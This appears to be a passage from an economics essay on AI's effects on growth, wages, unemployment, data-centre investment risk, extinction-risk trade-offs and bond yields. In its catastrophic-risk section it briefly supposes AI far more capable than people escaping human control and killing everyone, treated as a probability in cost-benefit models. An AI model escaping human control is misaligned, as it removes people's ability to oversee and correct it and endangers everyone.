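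Some decisions have to be made before this evidence is available. *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh is preparing for outcomes ranging from stronger productivity to higher unemployment. The central bank has to set interest rates to suit whichever outcome occurs, though other shocks may hide the early signs.

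### Unequal gains and unemployment

In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times as much as cognitive workers lose, so the winners could compensate them and still be better off. Korinek and colleagues estimate that compensation would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together. Everyone else would keep a gain of more than 20%. No government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

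Compensating workers could be harder to afford if AI brings smaller gains. Suppose AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as fully as in the extreme one, creates no new tasks and runs on equipment that is slow to build. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been takes 84% of the gain. This outcome, so-so automation on a national scale, does not require human-level AI.

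Whether workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly employers adjust pay. In the extreme scenario, if pay for cognitive work adjusts immediately, it falls by 42% and unemployment among cognitive workers hardly changes. If it adjusts very slowly, it ends up slightly above its level without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers are out of work.

In Karger and colleagues' survey, 72% of economists supported retraining, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining would help most where workers have other jobs to move into, as in the substantial scenario, in which other occupations grow by nearly 5%. It would do less to counter the fall in the labour share.

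### Overbuilding if human-level AI is late

A data centre owner who correctly predicts human-level AI can still lose money by investing too early. Suppose $100 of chips last five years and earn $10 a year from today's uses, or $60 a year once human-level AI arrives. If it arrives after those five years, the chips will have earned only $50.

| Human-level AI arrives | Earnings over five years |
|---|---|
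| Immediately | $300 |
| After two years | $200 |
| After four years | $100 |
| After five years or more | $50 |

Each year of delay costs the owner $50, half the price of the chips. Even before paying for electricity or staff, the owner breaks even only if human-level AI arrives within four years. A delay of 18 months, about the difference between the forecast in *AI 2027* and the later end of Lifland and Kokotajlo's range, would cost $75.

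Lenders share this risk, and it is hard to tell who they are. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, argues that complexity and financial innovation now make it hard for the Federal Reserve to identify them. Losses from a delay could therefore fall on pension funds or insurers that few people think of as AI investors.

Workers might benefit from the same mistake. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, average pay is 9% lower than without AI if equipment is hard to add, but 30% higher if the economy can add any amount of it at an unchanged return. When equipment is plentiful, its owners cannot charge as much for it, so workers keep more of the gain. The model does not include the recession that a financial crash could cause, and such a recession could easily cancel this benefit.

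### Catastrophic risk

Some researchers fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. The same systems would bring the largest gains, so counting only the gains makes the prospect of such AI look better than it is.

Jones examined this trade-off in a 2024 paper on growth and existential risk. In a simplified version, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and society can stop using it at any time. The right moment to stop depends on how people value extra income compared with staying alive. If Americans value a life at about $10 million and have 40 years left, each year is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when:

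value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

Here the right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10, so society should carry on until the ratio has risen from 6 to 10.

| How people value extra income | Years of AI use | Income when they stop | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is worth the same | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Each doubling is worth half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |

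Both rows use ordinary assumptions in economics, yet one implies accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other a one-in-23 chance. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that the acceptable risk is extremely sensitive to the assumed level of risk aversion. It concludes that society spends far too little on making AI safe, even under the more risk-tolerant assumption. The acceptable risk also rises if AI lengthens lives, because people are then weighing one risk of death against another.

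The same reasoning gives a rough limit on the acceptable extinction risk in the expected-value example. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a 1% chance of extinction is as bad as a permanent 6% fall in everyone's income. A one-off risk of about 1% would cancel the expected gain of 6.7%. For people who live on wages and expect to gain only 0.8%, a risk of about one in 700 would cancel the gain. These limits are too strict if the gains keep growing after 2030, as they probably would in the extreme scenario, but they show that even a small omitted risk could change the answer.

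### When a small chance of a huge gain decides everything

Expected values can justify almost any spending if the possible gain is large enough. For example, adding a 1% chance that AI makes everyone a hundred times richer would raise expected income by 99%, far more than all three scenarios together. Someone who had made up the 1% could use it to defend almost any budget.

One problem is that the calculation values a billionaire's next dollar as much as a poor person's. If each doubling of income is worth the same, the 1% chance is worth as much as a certain 4.7% rise in income. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, the chance is worth a certain rise of only 1%. Valuing income more realistically reduces the value of the gain but not the risk of extinction, so a consistent version of the argument supports caution at least as much as spending.

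A second correction is to count only the gains that the spending causes. Suppose the only effect of a year of data centre construction were to raise the chance of the extreme scenario from 10% to 11% and lower the chance of the modest one by the same amount. The expected gain would be 1% of the difference between 32.4% and 1.6%, or about 0.3% of GDP, which is roughly $100 billion a year in 2030. That could justify a lot of spending, but not an unlimited amount. If construction raised the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, the gain would be about $10 billion a year. The $750 billion that companies are spending in 2026 also buys ordinary partial automation, whose benefits are easier to estimate and should make up most of the case for the spending.

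### What bond yields say about investors' beliefs

Investors who expect human-level AI soon should behave differently today, which gives a partial check on made-up probabilities. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. The simplest version of the theory gives:

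real interest rate ≈ impatience + value placed on smoothing income × expected growth + annual chance of extinction

If people discount the future by 1% a year and their preference for smooth consumption over time has a value of 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate (the return after inflation) of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A 1% annual chance of extinction raises either rate by one percentage point. Long-term real rates were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

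Real interest rates are no longer so low. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, reports that the 30-year version sold in August at its highest real yield since 2001.

These yields show that investors do not consider explosive growth in the next decade likely, since that would imply rates closer to 11%. The yields do not rule out that investors see a small chance of it. In the simple formula, a 10% chance that growth averages 10% over the next ten years raises the ten-year yield by only about 0.6 percentage points. The effect is small because a bond's payment is worth little to people who have become very rich, so the bond's price mostly reflects scenarios with ordinary growth.

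Many other things move yields by 0.6 points. The ordinary 30-year yield rose by that much in the year to 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after President Trump's tariff announcement and again after the war with Iran began. Heavy borrowing for data centres may also be raising rates, whether or not they pay off.

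Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has argued that high real interest rates reflect rapid growth to come. In Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn answers that the link is clear in a simple model but hard to find in the historical data. Chow and colleagues have since found the link across countries using medium-term rates.

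*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) avoids some of these problems by tracking US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields *fell*, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected artificial general intelligence sooner.

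On the simple theory, a fall in yields after good news about AI means that investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which is odd. Other explanations fit better with the rest of the evidence. AI's gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, and their savings would push rates down. Faster growth could also make government debt safer, which would lower yields too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall after releases of closed models and rise after releases of models that anyone can download.

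A paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), works through the first of these ideas. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If that is possible, neither the low rates of 2023 nor the higher rates of 2026 are good evidence about the prospect of human-level AI. But without a fear of default, real yields of 8% or 10% would be hard to explain unless investors expected extraordinary growth or a serious chance of catastrophe.
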